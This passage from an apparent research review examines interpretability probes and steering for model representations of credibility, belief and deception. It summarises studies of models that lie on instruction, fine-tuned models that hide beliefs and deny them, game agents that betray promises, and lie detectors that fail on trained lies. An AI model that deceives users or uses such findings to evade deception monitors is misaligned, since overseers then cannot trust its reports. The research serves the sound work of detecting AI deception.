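This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that it represents credibility. Liao and Cao steered the model only on the reputable outlets, so anything that made "No" more likely for them would have narrowed the gap. A better test would be to steer the model while asking whether the outlet is unreliable. A direction for low credibility should then make "Yes" more likely, while a direction for the word "No" should make "Yes" less likely.

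A plain instruction worked better than steering. When Liao and Cao told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet, the gap fell 89%, to 0.65, and the effect of the article's quality rose from 3.29 to 8.02. The model can therefore judge by the evidence but doesn't fully do so by default.

The instruction might have removed the model's estimate of the outlet's reliability or only stopped the estimate from affecting the answer. Running the probe under the instruction could distinguish the two. If the probe still gave *The New York Times* a high reading when the model answered "No", it would be detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

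### Source preferences in text

Instructions don't always have this effect. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) had twelve language models choose among three news reports of each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which reports the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Liao and Cao may have got a different result because they also told their model what to rely on instead. In a separate shopping task, Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, and it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

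The same study shows why one credibility score per source may not be enough. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for medical papers, but in only 19% for computer vision papers. A probe trained only on medical papers could score the journal as reliable in every field.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources, which have no reputation for a model to remember. They gave thirteen models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or product, and measured how naming a source for each table changed the answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models stated the same preference more strongly in 139 of 195 comparisons, but stated the opposite preference in 38.

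Liao and Cao's probe predicts a model's answer to a direct question, but the model may not rely on the estimate behind that answer when two sources disagree. A probe would be more convincing if it also predicted which of two conflicting claims the model accepted.

A model may also prefer a source's claim for reasons other than the source's reliability. When Schuster and colleagues showed models a social media user's table twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's. Repeating a claim doesn't change the user's track record, so a reliability probe should give the user the same reading whether the table appears once or twice. If the reading rises with repetition, the probe is probably detecting support for the claim.

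### The model is the only observer

Liao and Cao always ask for the model's own judgement, so "This outlet is credible" and "I find this outlet credible" predict the same score for every image, and none of the checks above can separate them. In terms of Kenny's social relations model, the study has only one row of ratings. The correlation with professional ratings doesn't separate them either, because the model's personal opinion can agree with other people's.

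Adding readers to the text would help separate them. Suppose auditors checked 50 stories in an invented newspaper, the *Harbour Post*, and found 48 accurate. Bob distrusts the paper and Carol trusts it, both out of family habit, so their views are not evidence about its accuracy. The prompt gives these facts, then asks for Bob's view, Carol's view or the model's own. In a fourth version, the model plays a reader who distrusts the paper. A probe trained on plain questions about other newspapers could then give three patterns of readings.

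| What the probe reads | Bob's view | Carol's view | The model's view | The model as a distrustful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's reliability | High | High | High | High |
| The model's present opinion | High | High | High | Low |
| The opinion the question asks for | Low | High | High | Low |

Only the first pattern is agent-neutral. Bob and Carol's disagreement rules out the third, but telling the first two apart requires changing the model's own point of view. Half of the newspapers should have poor records, and Bob and Carol should each trust good and bad papers equally often. Otherwise the probe could learn that Carol is usually right.

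Real outlets would be useful for a second round. The *Daily Mail* is a good candidate because the model gave it +1.48, while professional raters ranked it second from last. Stating the outlet's record in the prompt could show whether the probe follows that record or the model's earlier impression.

### Do probes read the coming answer?

In the table above, a probe that detected only whether the model was about to answer "Yes" would also produce the third pattern. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of problem is widespread, and that probes for correctness, safety and social bias mostly read the probability the model assigns to an answer. The paper groups all the texts that give the same answer into a "basin" and adds up their probabilities to get the basin's mass. If a model would write "Yes" with probability 0.4 and "Yes, it is"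 with probability 0.2, and no other text meant the same, the "yes" basin would have a mass of 0.6.

To separate correctness from probability, they trained probes on two sets of paired correct and wrong answers. The model gave the correct answer more probability in one set and the wrong answer more in the other, but the labels marked the correct answer in both. They tested both kinds of probe on the same new questions and compared them with a baseline that picked the answer whose words had the highest average probability under the model. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the first set beat the baseline and probes trained on the second fell below it.

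They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to favour the more probable of the two. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. Steering was confounded by probability too. In Gemma-3-4B, a direction built to favour correct answers gave more help to whichever answer was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong.

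These experiments show that a probe's labels don't determine what the probe learns. They are weaker evidence about whether models represent the concepts at all, because a model usually gives high probability to what it represents as true, and it may have been wrong about the second set of pairs. If it had a direction for "this is true", labels that contradicted that representation would teach a probe to read the direction with its sign reversed. Yu and colleagues also studied properties of answers, whereas reliability is a property of a character in the text and shouldn't change because of a question about the weather.

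Sometimes no linear probe can distinguish a model's estimate of reliability from the output it is about to produce. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes an artificial process, called Mess3, in which an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state are linearly equivalent to the next-token probabilities, so any linear probe that reads one can also read the other. A reliability study has the same problem if its only question is "Is this source credible?", because a higher reliability estimate always makes "Yes" more likely.

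Reversing half of the questions would break this link. Let r be +1 if Alice is reliable and −1 if not, and let q be +1 for "Is Alice reliable?" and −1 for "Is Alice unreliable?" If +1 stands for "Yes", the correct answer is:

answer = r × q

This is the same kind of product as a disc's colour in Othello, so a probe that reads only the answer is right about Alice half the time, while one that reads r is always right. This works as described only if the model answers correctly, so the facts about Alice should be easy to follow.

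In at least one study, probes read more than the answer the model was about to give. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight models 80 questions in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained linear probes only on questions where the evidence and common sense agree. On the contradictory questions, the probes recovered the answer that the evidence supports at least 97% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 35% to 53% of the time. Probes that read only the models' upcoming answers would have made the same mistakes as the models.

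*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Its probes' scores correlated only moderately with the probability that the model gave each sentence. Researchers can also trace which of a model's internal features contribute to a probe's score, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does. If features for angry language contributed most to a reliability probe's score, the probe would probably be detecting complaints.

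### The best direction for reading may not be the best for steering

A probe can predict a property well by relying on something that is merely correlated with it. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations differ between stories about reliable and unreliable people. The first is the model's estimate of the person's reliability. Its mean differs by 2 between the groups, with a variance of 4 within each group. The second measures how formal the writing is. Its mean differs by only 1, but its variance within each group is 0.25.

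Dividing each difference by its variance gives the best linear probe, (0.5, 4), which relies mainly on formality. If the numbers follow a bell curve, this probe ranks a reliable person above an unreliable one 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the plain difference between the averages, (2, 1). But suppose the model's advice depends only on the first number. Steering one unit along the plain difference changes that number by 0.89, compared with 0.12 along the probe's direction.

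Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a series of directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They matched the directions by how much each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the averages than the best probe was. Across ten layers, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 cases.

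How well the best probe's direction steers the model depends on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference, but for sentiment it worked about as well. The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found almost no correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there in one case, and a correlation of 0.64 in another.

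A model may still use a property even if steering along the probe's direction does nothing. In Ding and Zhang's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction they had found cut the difference between the model's predictions for paired questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving the activation along the direction they had found hardly affected the model's answers. Copying the whole activation from a matching question corrected 57% of the wrong ones.

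*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information, because the model might keep a second copy along another direction. A new probe trained after the removal would still find that copy. Liao and Cao's results have a related gap. They showed that their probe's direction predicts the answer and that steering with a different direction, taken from the sparse autoencoder, changes it, but the two directions may not represent the same thing.

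A probe direction can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, using 36 pairs of prompts around the same tasks. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, while directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so adding more tasks would not have revealed this dependence on the prompts. The choice of prompts also determined whether larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more or less aware of being tested. A reliability direction built from "Alice is trustworthy" and "Alice is untrustworthy" could depend on its wording just as much, so researchers should build several directions from different wordings and compare them.

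Even successful steering may change an answer without changing the estimate behind it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied models' beliefs about how often a coin lands heads. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The current estimate therefore doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

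Li and colleagues steered models towards the answer that a different record of tosses would have produced, then showed them sixteen new tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the steered change remained, compared with 42% of the difference produced by a real record. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered change in place, so the new tosses had caused the reduction. But in Qwen3.8-27B, 40% of the change remained when they steered at sixteen positions, slightly more than the 29% for a real record.

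The same test would work for reliability. A researcher could steer a model until it calls Alice reliable, then add reports that she missed three repayments. For comparison, the researcher could add the same reports to a story in which Alice had repaid her earlier loans, without steering the model. If the steered estimate of her reliability fell much faster, steering would have changed the model's answer about Alice without making it as resistant to contrary evidence as a good repayment record would.

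## Extending the search to beliefs, intent and deception

Counting Alice's broken promises gives a fair estimate of her reliability, but it doesn't show what she was trying to do, because the same conduct can serve several aims. Her aims can also shift from one conversation to the next while her record hardly changes. Whether she meant to deceive anyone depends on what she believed at the time. If she tells Bob that an unsafe bridge is safe, for example, she may be lying or mistaken.

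| Alice believes the bridge is | The bridge is | Her statement is | She is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | True | Honest |
| Safe | Unsafe | False | Honestly mistaken |
| Unsafe | Safe | True | Trying to deceive Bob |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | False | Lying |

Checking only whether Alice's statements are true doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, and it misses a failed attempt to deceive, in which she says something true that she believes is false. Let s be +1 if Alice says the bridge is safe and −1 if she says it is unsafe, and let b be +1 or −1 for what she believes. She is sincere when s × b = +1. This is the same kind of product as the colour of an Othello disc, so a linear probe can't compute her sincerity from separate representations of what she said and what she believed. The network must already have compared the two, so a search for intent has to start with beliefs.

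### A network built to watch others

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others "theory of mind". In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues built a network for this purpose, called ToMnet, before language models were good enough to study in this way. According to Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), ToMnet modelled simulated agents solely from their behaviour. One part compressed an agent's past behaviour into a short vector, or embedding, and another used that vector to predict what the agent would do next.

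Such an embedding describes an agent from the outside, because the observer does not play the game and has no stake in its outcome. But a network with a single observer does not need to separate facts about the agent from facts about the observer's position, just as Hauser's desert ant does not need to represent itself. To test for neutrality, a researcher could train several observers that see different parts of the scene and check whether a probe trained on one observer's embeddings works on another's.

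### What a character believes and what is true

Zhu and colleagues looked for representations of a story character's beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they then trained one linear probe to predict whether the character believes the statement and another to predict whether an all-knowing reader, called the oracle, would believe it.

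Linear probes could read the oracle's view from many heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. This is impressive because Noor believes the true statement only after seeing the swap and the false one only after missing it. Noor's view is therefore another product, which a linear probe can't work out from separate representations of whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap.

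The oracle result may have a simpler explanation. The pitcher ends up with almond milk in both versions of Noor's story, so the true statement always names the milk the coworker added last. A probe could get the oracle's view right by detecting whether a statement matches the most recent change, without any representation of truth.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while Mistral answered questions about what characters believe. The last column below gives the share of scenarios in which Mistral answered correctly for both versions of the story.

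| Direction added | Character knows | Character doesn't know | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The combined direction nearly doubled the share of scenarios in which Mistral got both versions right, so it probably did more than bias the answers. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek choose the false-belief answer more often, whether or not it was correct.

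In a harder task, the model has to infer a belief from what a character does, which is closer to judging intent. Applying directions from the previous task raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 91% to 73%. It got both versions right in only 22% of scenarios, up from 16%.

### Do these codes concern beliefs at all?

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later repeated the probing on models that process video as well as text, and reported that many attention heads captured the character's belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that Bortoletto and colleagues could read the oracle's view in the earliest layers, while a character's belief emerged at intermediate depth. Such an early representation of the truth would fit the suspicion that the oracle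 probe relies on shallow features.

A more serious challenge comes from *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). The paper compares false beliefs with two other things that can go out of date but don't involve a mind. One is a photograph of a scene that has since changed, and the other is a Python variable that keeps a copy of an old value after the original changes.

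Sahin and colleagues measured how much patching each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B changed the model's answer. The heads that mattered for detecting an outdated belief were mostly the ones that mattered for detecting an outdated photograph or code variable. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with that for photographs. When they steered 22 of these heads during questions about beliefs, a direction learned from photographs had slightly more effect than one learned from beliefs (23.2 against 20.9 in logits). The belief direction transferred less well to questions about code, where it had only 36% of the code direction's effect. They leave open whether the model also has some mechanisms specific to beliefs.

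A probe for "Bob has a false belief" might therefore detect only "this record no longer matches the world". That representation would pass many tests of neutrality, because it would be the same for Bob, Carol and a photograph. But it would not indicate Alice's intent, because Bob's belief about the bridge is equally wrong whether Alice lied to him or made an honest mistake.

### Whose view is the all-knowing one?

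Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle's view as the model's own belief. It could instead be an agent-neutral record of what is true in the story. Their stories can't distinguish the two, because the model's only information about Noor's pitcher comes from the narrator.

Steele and colleagues studied how models distinguish a belief from the facts, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They randomised the order of the clauses so that the latest colour was not always the true one. They found a small set of directions that controls which colour a model gives when asked what Anna thinks. The same directions controlled the answer about reality almost as well, with 95%, 89% and 87% of the original effect in three models. The models apparently store "blue" in the same form whether it is Anna's opinion or a fact.

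Whether the model answered with the belief or the fact depended on a separate set of directions at the end of the question. To test these, the researchers copied them from a question about someone else's belief about a different object in a different colour. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and it never gave the colour from the other text. A mirror-image set switched the answer back to the real colour. Steele and colleagues call these directions routers.

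If models represent "unreliable" the way they represent "blue", they would use the same direction for "unreliable" in Bob's opinion, in Carol's opinion and in fact, and a probe for it would transfer between all three. But the probe's reading at the end of a question would depend on which of the three the question was about. If Bob wrongly distrusts Alice, the probe would read "unreliable" on a question about Bob's view and "reliable" on one about the facts. An agent-neutral direction could therefore still carry one agent's judgement. Steele and colleagues tested only colours and materials, so it is a guess that traits work the same way.

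Even "in reality" only means that the narrator vouches for a claim. To test whether a model's record of reality is its own opinion, a researcher could use a novel in which the Sun circles the Earth, Dan rejects this and Erin accepts it. "The Earth circles the Sun" is then false in the novel but true as far as the model knows. An oracle probe trained on everyday stories would read low on this sentence if it follows the facts of the story, and high if it follows the model's own knowledge. Including both Dan and Erin would show whether the probe follows a character's belief instead.

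Ding and Zhang's probes followed the stated evidence even when it went against common sense, which gives some reason to expect a low reading. But a code for what is true in the text would be neutral only among the characters, because the reader is the same in every case. Nobody seems to have varied the reader.

### Reading an opponent in a game

In games, researchers can check a model's picture of another agent against a known answer because they control the opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent picks each with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The paper also used a version of poker with three players and twenty cards, and a word game in which one player, the chameleon, secretly doesn't know the word the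 others are hinting at.

The researchers used linear probes to predict the opponent's strategy, the opponent's hidden card or the chameleon's identity from the model's activations just before it acted. They also asked the model the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on four of five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

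Decoding the opponent's strategy is the weakest evidence that a model represents another agent. If the opponent has chosen B in six of eight rounds, anyone can estimate the probability at 75% by counting, and a linear predictor given only the game's history was nearly as accurate as the probe. Decoding the opponent's type is stronger evidence. In the hardest version, the two possible types had different payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play, which is close to inferring an agent's aim from its behavior. A predictor given only the history did barely better than chance here. The probes' accuracy was above 75% in the larger models when the prompt stated each type's strategy, but it fell below 65%, sometimes almost to chance, when the task needed more steps.

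The models also made poor use of the information the probes could decode. A player who always played the best response to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between choosing at random and playing perfectly.

The models may still have acted on their representations of the opponent. The paper's example prompt gives the model 9.6 or 7.9 points for B and 4.2 or 4.4 for A, so B is better whatever the opponent does, but the model still chose A in some of the rounds shown. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all such games have an action that is always better. In those games, the shortfall comes from misreading the payoffs or favouring one letter, not from anything to do with the opponent. Steering tests more directly whether the models use their representations of the opponent. Pushing the activations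 towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked how a model represented its opponent as it reasoned. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better by cooperating than by both defecting. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five simple programs and could see only the last ten rounds. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about which program it was facing and recorded the probabilities it gave the five answers.

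| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Probability of the best action after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 94% |
| Acts at random | 0% | 26% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last action | 49% | 51% | 35% |

Random guessing would identify the opponent correctly 20% of the time. The model hardly ever recognised the random opponent but played well against it, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent who ignores what you do. Good play is therefore poor evidence that a model has identified its opponent correctly. An opponent's conduct can also hide its policy. Once the model and the copying opponent have both defected for ten rounds, the history looks exactly like a game against a program that always defects. In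 95% of the rounds against the copying opponent that ended with a wrong identification, the model had earlier made the right one and then abandoned it.

The multiple-choice question measures what the model is ready to output, so the team also used a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely later. In 74% of all rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared in these readings but not in the model's written reasoning. They were most common against the random opponent and the one that always cooperates, and rarest against the one that always defects. An opponent that always cooperates is easy to exploit and never exploits anyone, so many of these readings probably reflect the model's own opportunity to exploit. Readings about the model being a victim appeared early in the reasoning and then faded. A probe for "exploitation" that ignored who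 was exploiting whom would mix the model's own intent with the intent it attributes to its opponent.

### An agent's own plan to deceive

The same team studied the model's own intent in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. Copies of Gemma-3-12B played the prisoner's dilemma and sent each other messages between rounds. The copies instructed to deceive defected in 83% of the rounds in which they had promised to cooperate. The game also reversed each player's choice 10% of the time, so a player could break a promise by accident.

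The researchers trained a probe to distinguish planned betrayals from rounds in which the deceptive player really had chosen to cooperate, using the player's activations at the moment of choosing. The probe's AUC was 1.00. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random betrayal above a random cooperative round, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier given only facts from the prompt, such as the persona and both players' defection rates, scored 0.76, and one given the player's private reasoning scored 0.50.

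Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were cooperative. Having so few doesn't bias the AUC, but it does make it less certain than it looks. Even if the probe classified all 25 correctly, the true error rate for such rounds could be as high as 11% (the 95% limit, treating the rounds as independent).

A bigger problem is that the probe may have detected the choice to defect rather than deception. Every round in the comparison included a promise to cooperate, so a planned betrayal was any round in which the model chose to defect. The researchers read the activations as the model declared that choice, so a probe for the word "defect" would score 1.00 without any representation of deceit. It would help to add rounds in which a player openly announced that it would defect and then did, because only a probe for the choice should score high in them.

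The deceptive aim also came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that attributing deception to a model itself requires showing that the prospect of misleading the listener helps cause what the model prefers to say, and that the aim belongs to the model independently of the prompt or of a pattern in its errors. The game experiment shows neither. Its players had a stated persona, so their intent is closer to a character's than to the model's own.

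Sobotka and colleagues' probes decode facts about somebody else, whereas this probe decodes the plan of the agent whose activations it uses. Neither study tested its probes on the other kind of target, so the two studies don't show whether a model encodes "I plan to betray you" and "you plan to betray me" similarly.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Researchers have already trained many lie-detection probes on models' own lies. If a model encodes deception in an agent-neutral form, these probes should also respond when a character lies. The first difficulty in testing this is deciding what counts as a lie when the model is playing a part.

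von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play fifteen characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They collected 8,916 answers, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant, and ran eight probes from earlier work on them. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says by default, even when the character would sincerely believe it. Their reason is practical, since a user who hears a falsehood is misinformed either way.

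Most of the earlier probes initially scored AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, while every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the same character's instruction. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]".

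| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Right answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

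An AUC of 0.33 means that the probe usually rated the character's falsehood as more truthful than the truth. It may have been tracking the character's view, or only detecting that a flat-earther who describes a round Earth is out of character. The second explanation is plausible because the AUC of 0.03 in the last column means that the probe almost always scored a wrong answer that followed instructions higher than a right answer that didn't.

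The new probe's training data included questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so the probe learned to ignore whether the model was obeying instructions. Its success shows that a probe can still read the model's representation of what the assistant takes to be true, whichever character the model is playing. This is a kind of neutrality, but only about statements. In the table about the bridge, such a probe would separate true statements from false ones, so it would flag both Alice's honest mistake and her lie. It would not flag her when she tried to deceive Bob but happened to say something true.

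Sturgeon and colleagues, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), put the false statements in the user's turn instead of having the model produce them, as von Klinski and colleagues describe. But they used truth probes to study whether the role-playing model believed the statements, not whether the user who made them was lying.

### Lies on request, spontaneous lies and trained lies

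Even when the model is the only speaker, a probe for one kind of lie may miss another. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared cases where Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to deceive with cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of deception overlapped only partly, with a cosine of 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions.

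Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of the instructed cases correctly. Probes trained on instructed deception classified at most 89% of the spontaneous cases correctly, and when they also had to identify the kind of deception, they recognised only 16% of the spontaneous inventions. In steering, however, the direction from instructed deception had the larger effect. It raised the average score for invention on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous deception raised it only to 46. A judge model assigned these scores and agreed with a human on 85% of a sample.

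This complicates any comparison between speakers. If a model lies because someone told it to and a character lies for gain, both the speaker and the motive differ. If a probe failed to transfer between these cases, the difference in motive alone might be the cause.

Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 13 versions of two Qwen models that were fine-tuned to hide something. One version assumes that the user is female and chooses French word endings to match, but denies having any idea of the user's gender. When a prompt caused the lies, two earlier kinds of detector and a new one had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

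Cooney and colleagues point out that many earlier tests may not have involved lies. A model that has learned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. They therefore kept only models that stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning, and admit that this favours detectors that read the reasoning. They also found an error in how an influential earlier study had set its threshold. With the error corrected, the study's probe caught 73% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, down from at least 96%.

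Using fictional characters avoids this problem because the writer can specify that Alice saw the cracks in the bridge, whereas nobody can be sure what a fine-tuned model believes about the sky.

### Testing a lie detector on somebody else's lies

The direct test would be to train a probe on the model's own lies, apply it unchanged to another speaker's lies, and then do the reverse. A few searches in late 2026 found no study that does this, although several test whether probes transfer across other changes. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies in English, and it detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.00. However, the models were small, the lies were all instructed, and the speaker stayed the same. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of which the model under test had not generated. This separates writing a lie from reading one,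 but the transcripts are still conversations between a user and an assistant, and the assistant is still the one being tested for lying.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) has a design that would need little adaptation. To detect falsehoods, the paper either asks a model whether its last answer was inaccurate or shows it the answer as though another model had written it. The answer is the same in both conditions, and only the supposed speaker differs. The paper compares the model's replies, but one could also run a probe on the activations in both conditions.

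The same paper illustrates a problem with training such a probe. In one training pair, the assistant says in identical words that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The second statement counts as deceptive even though it is true. A probe trained this way might learn to detect the instruction, and would then miss Alice's lie because nobody had told her to lie.

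A fuller experiment would use facts that the model gets right when it has no reason to lie. In some texts the assistant would state or deny these facts to a user, and in others Alice would state or deny them to Bob after the story had established what she knew. Alice and the assistant should lie on request and on their own initiative equally often, and each should sometimes disobey an order to lie. Some of Alice's statements should be honest mistakes. The texts should also include later questions about Alice, when somebody else is speaking. A probe trained on the assistant's lies could then give four patterns of readings.

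| What the probe reads | The assistant lies | Alice lies | Alice is honestly mistaken | A later question about Alice's lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by anyone | High | High | Low | High |
| Deception by the present speaker | High | High | Low | Low |
| Deception by the assistant | High | Low | Low | Low |
| False statements | High | High | High | Low |

Only the first pattern would fit an agent-neutral code. The second is a serious possibility because Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions apply to whoever is speaking. The later question should also mention an honest character, so that the mere presence of a liar in the text can't produce a high reading.

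If a probe trained on the assistant's lies fails to detect other agents' lies, the model may still have a direction that represents deception by anyone. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly found a direction that revealed deception, removed it and trained a new probe on what was left. It found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. The failed probe might have used one that applies only to the assistant, while others apply to everyone. The researcher should therefore test a series of probes, each trained after removing the previous directions, choose among them using one set of stories, and confirm the result on another.

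Training on Alice and testing on the assistant would be more useful than the reverse, because the story fixes the labels for Alice. Steering could then test whether the model uses the same representation when it produces a lie. If adding the direction learned from Alice's lies made the assistant deceive the user more often, without also making it more obedient or more error-prone, that would be evidence that the representation contributes to the assistant's deception and doesn't merely correlate with it.

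## What a discovered representation could be used for

A direction that passed these tests would let people see how a model rates their own and others' reliability and intent. Developers could also check whether the model meets the standards it applies to other agents, or try to make it more honest by training on the direction. Nobody has found such a direction yet, so the evidence for these uses comes from related representations, such as a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age.

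### Showing people what a model assumes

Chatbots often tailor their answers to clues about the user, such as a mention of celebrating Kwanzaa or the phrase "no cap", without saying so. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the more such clues change a model's activations, the more its recommendations change. Some models also recognise individuals. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that frontier models can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user is a well-known AI researcher.

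In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that displays its guesses about the user. They used Llama-2-Chat-13B, which is now an old model. GPT-3.5 and Llama wrote 13,900 conversations for them, involving users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the model's activations at the last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

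A second set of probes, which read the end of the user's last message, was slightly less accurate but better for steering. For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions, steered its answers towards opposite kinds of user, and had GPT-4 match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time with these probes, compared with 80% to 93% with the first set. Steering could also have troubling effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said that there were no direct flights.

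Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then tried the dashboard, which shows the four guesses beside the chat and lets the user change them. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.1 on a seven-point scale), although five were uncomfortable with them. One woman got better answers after she changed the gender guess to male.

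The dashboard kept labeling one male user as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. The probe had apparently read the model's assumption correctly, even though the assumption was wrong. A dashboard should show what the model assumes about a user, so accuracy about users is an imperfect measure of its quality.

### A model of the user or of the user's words?

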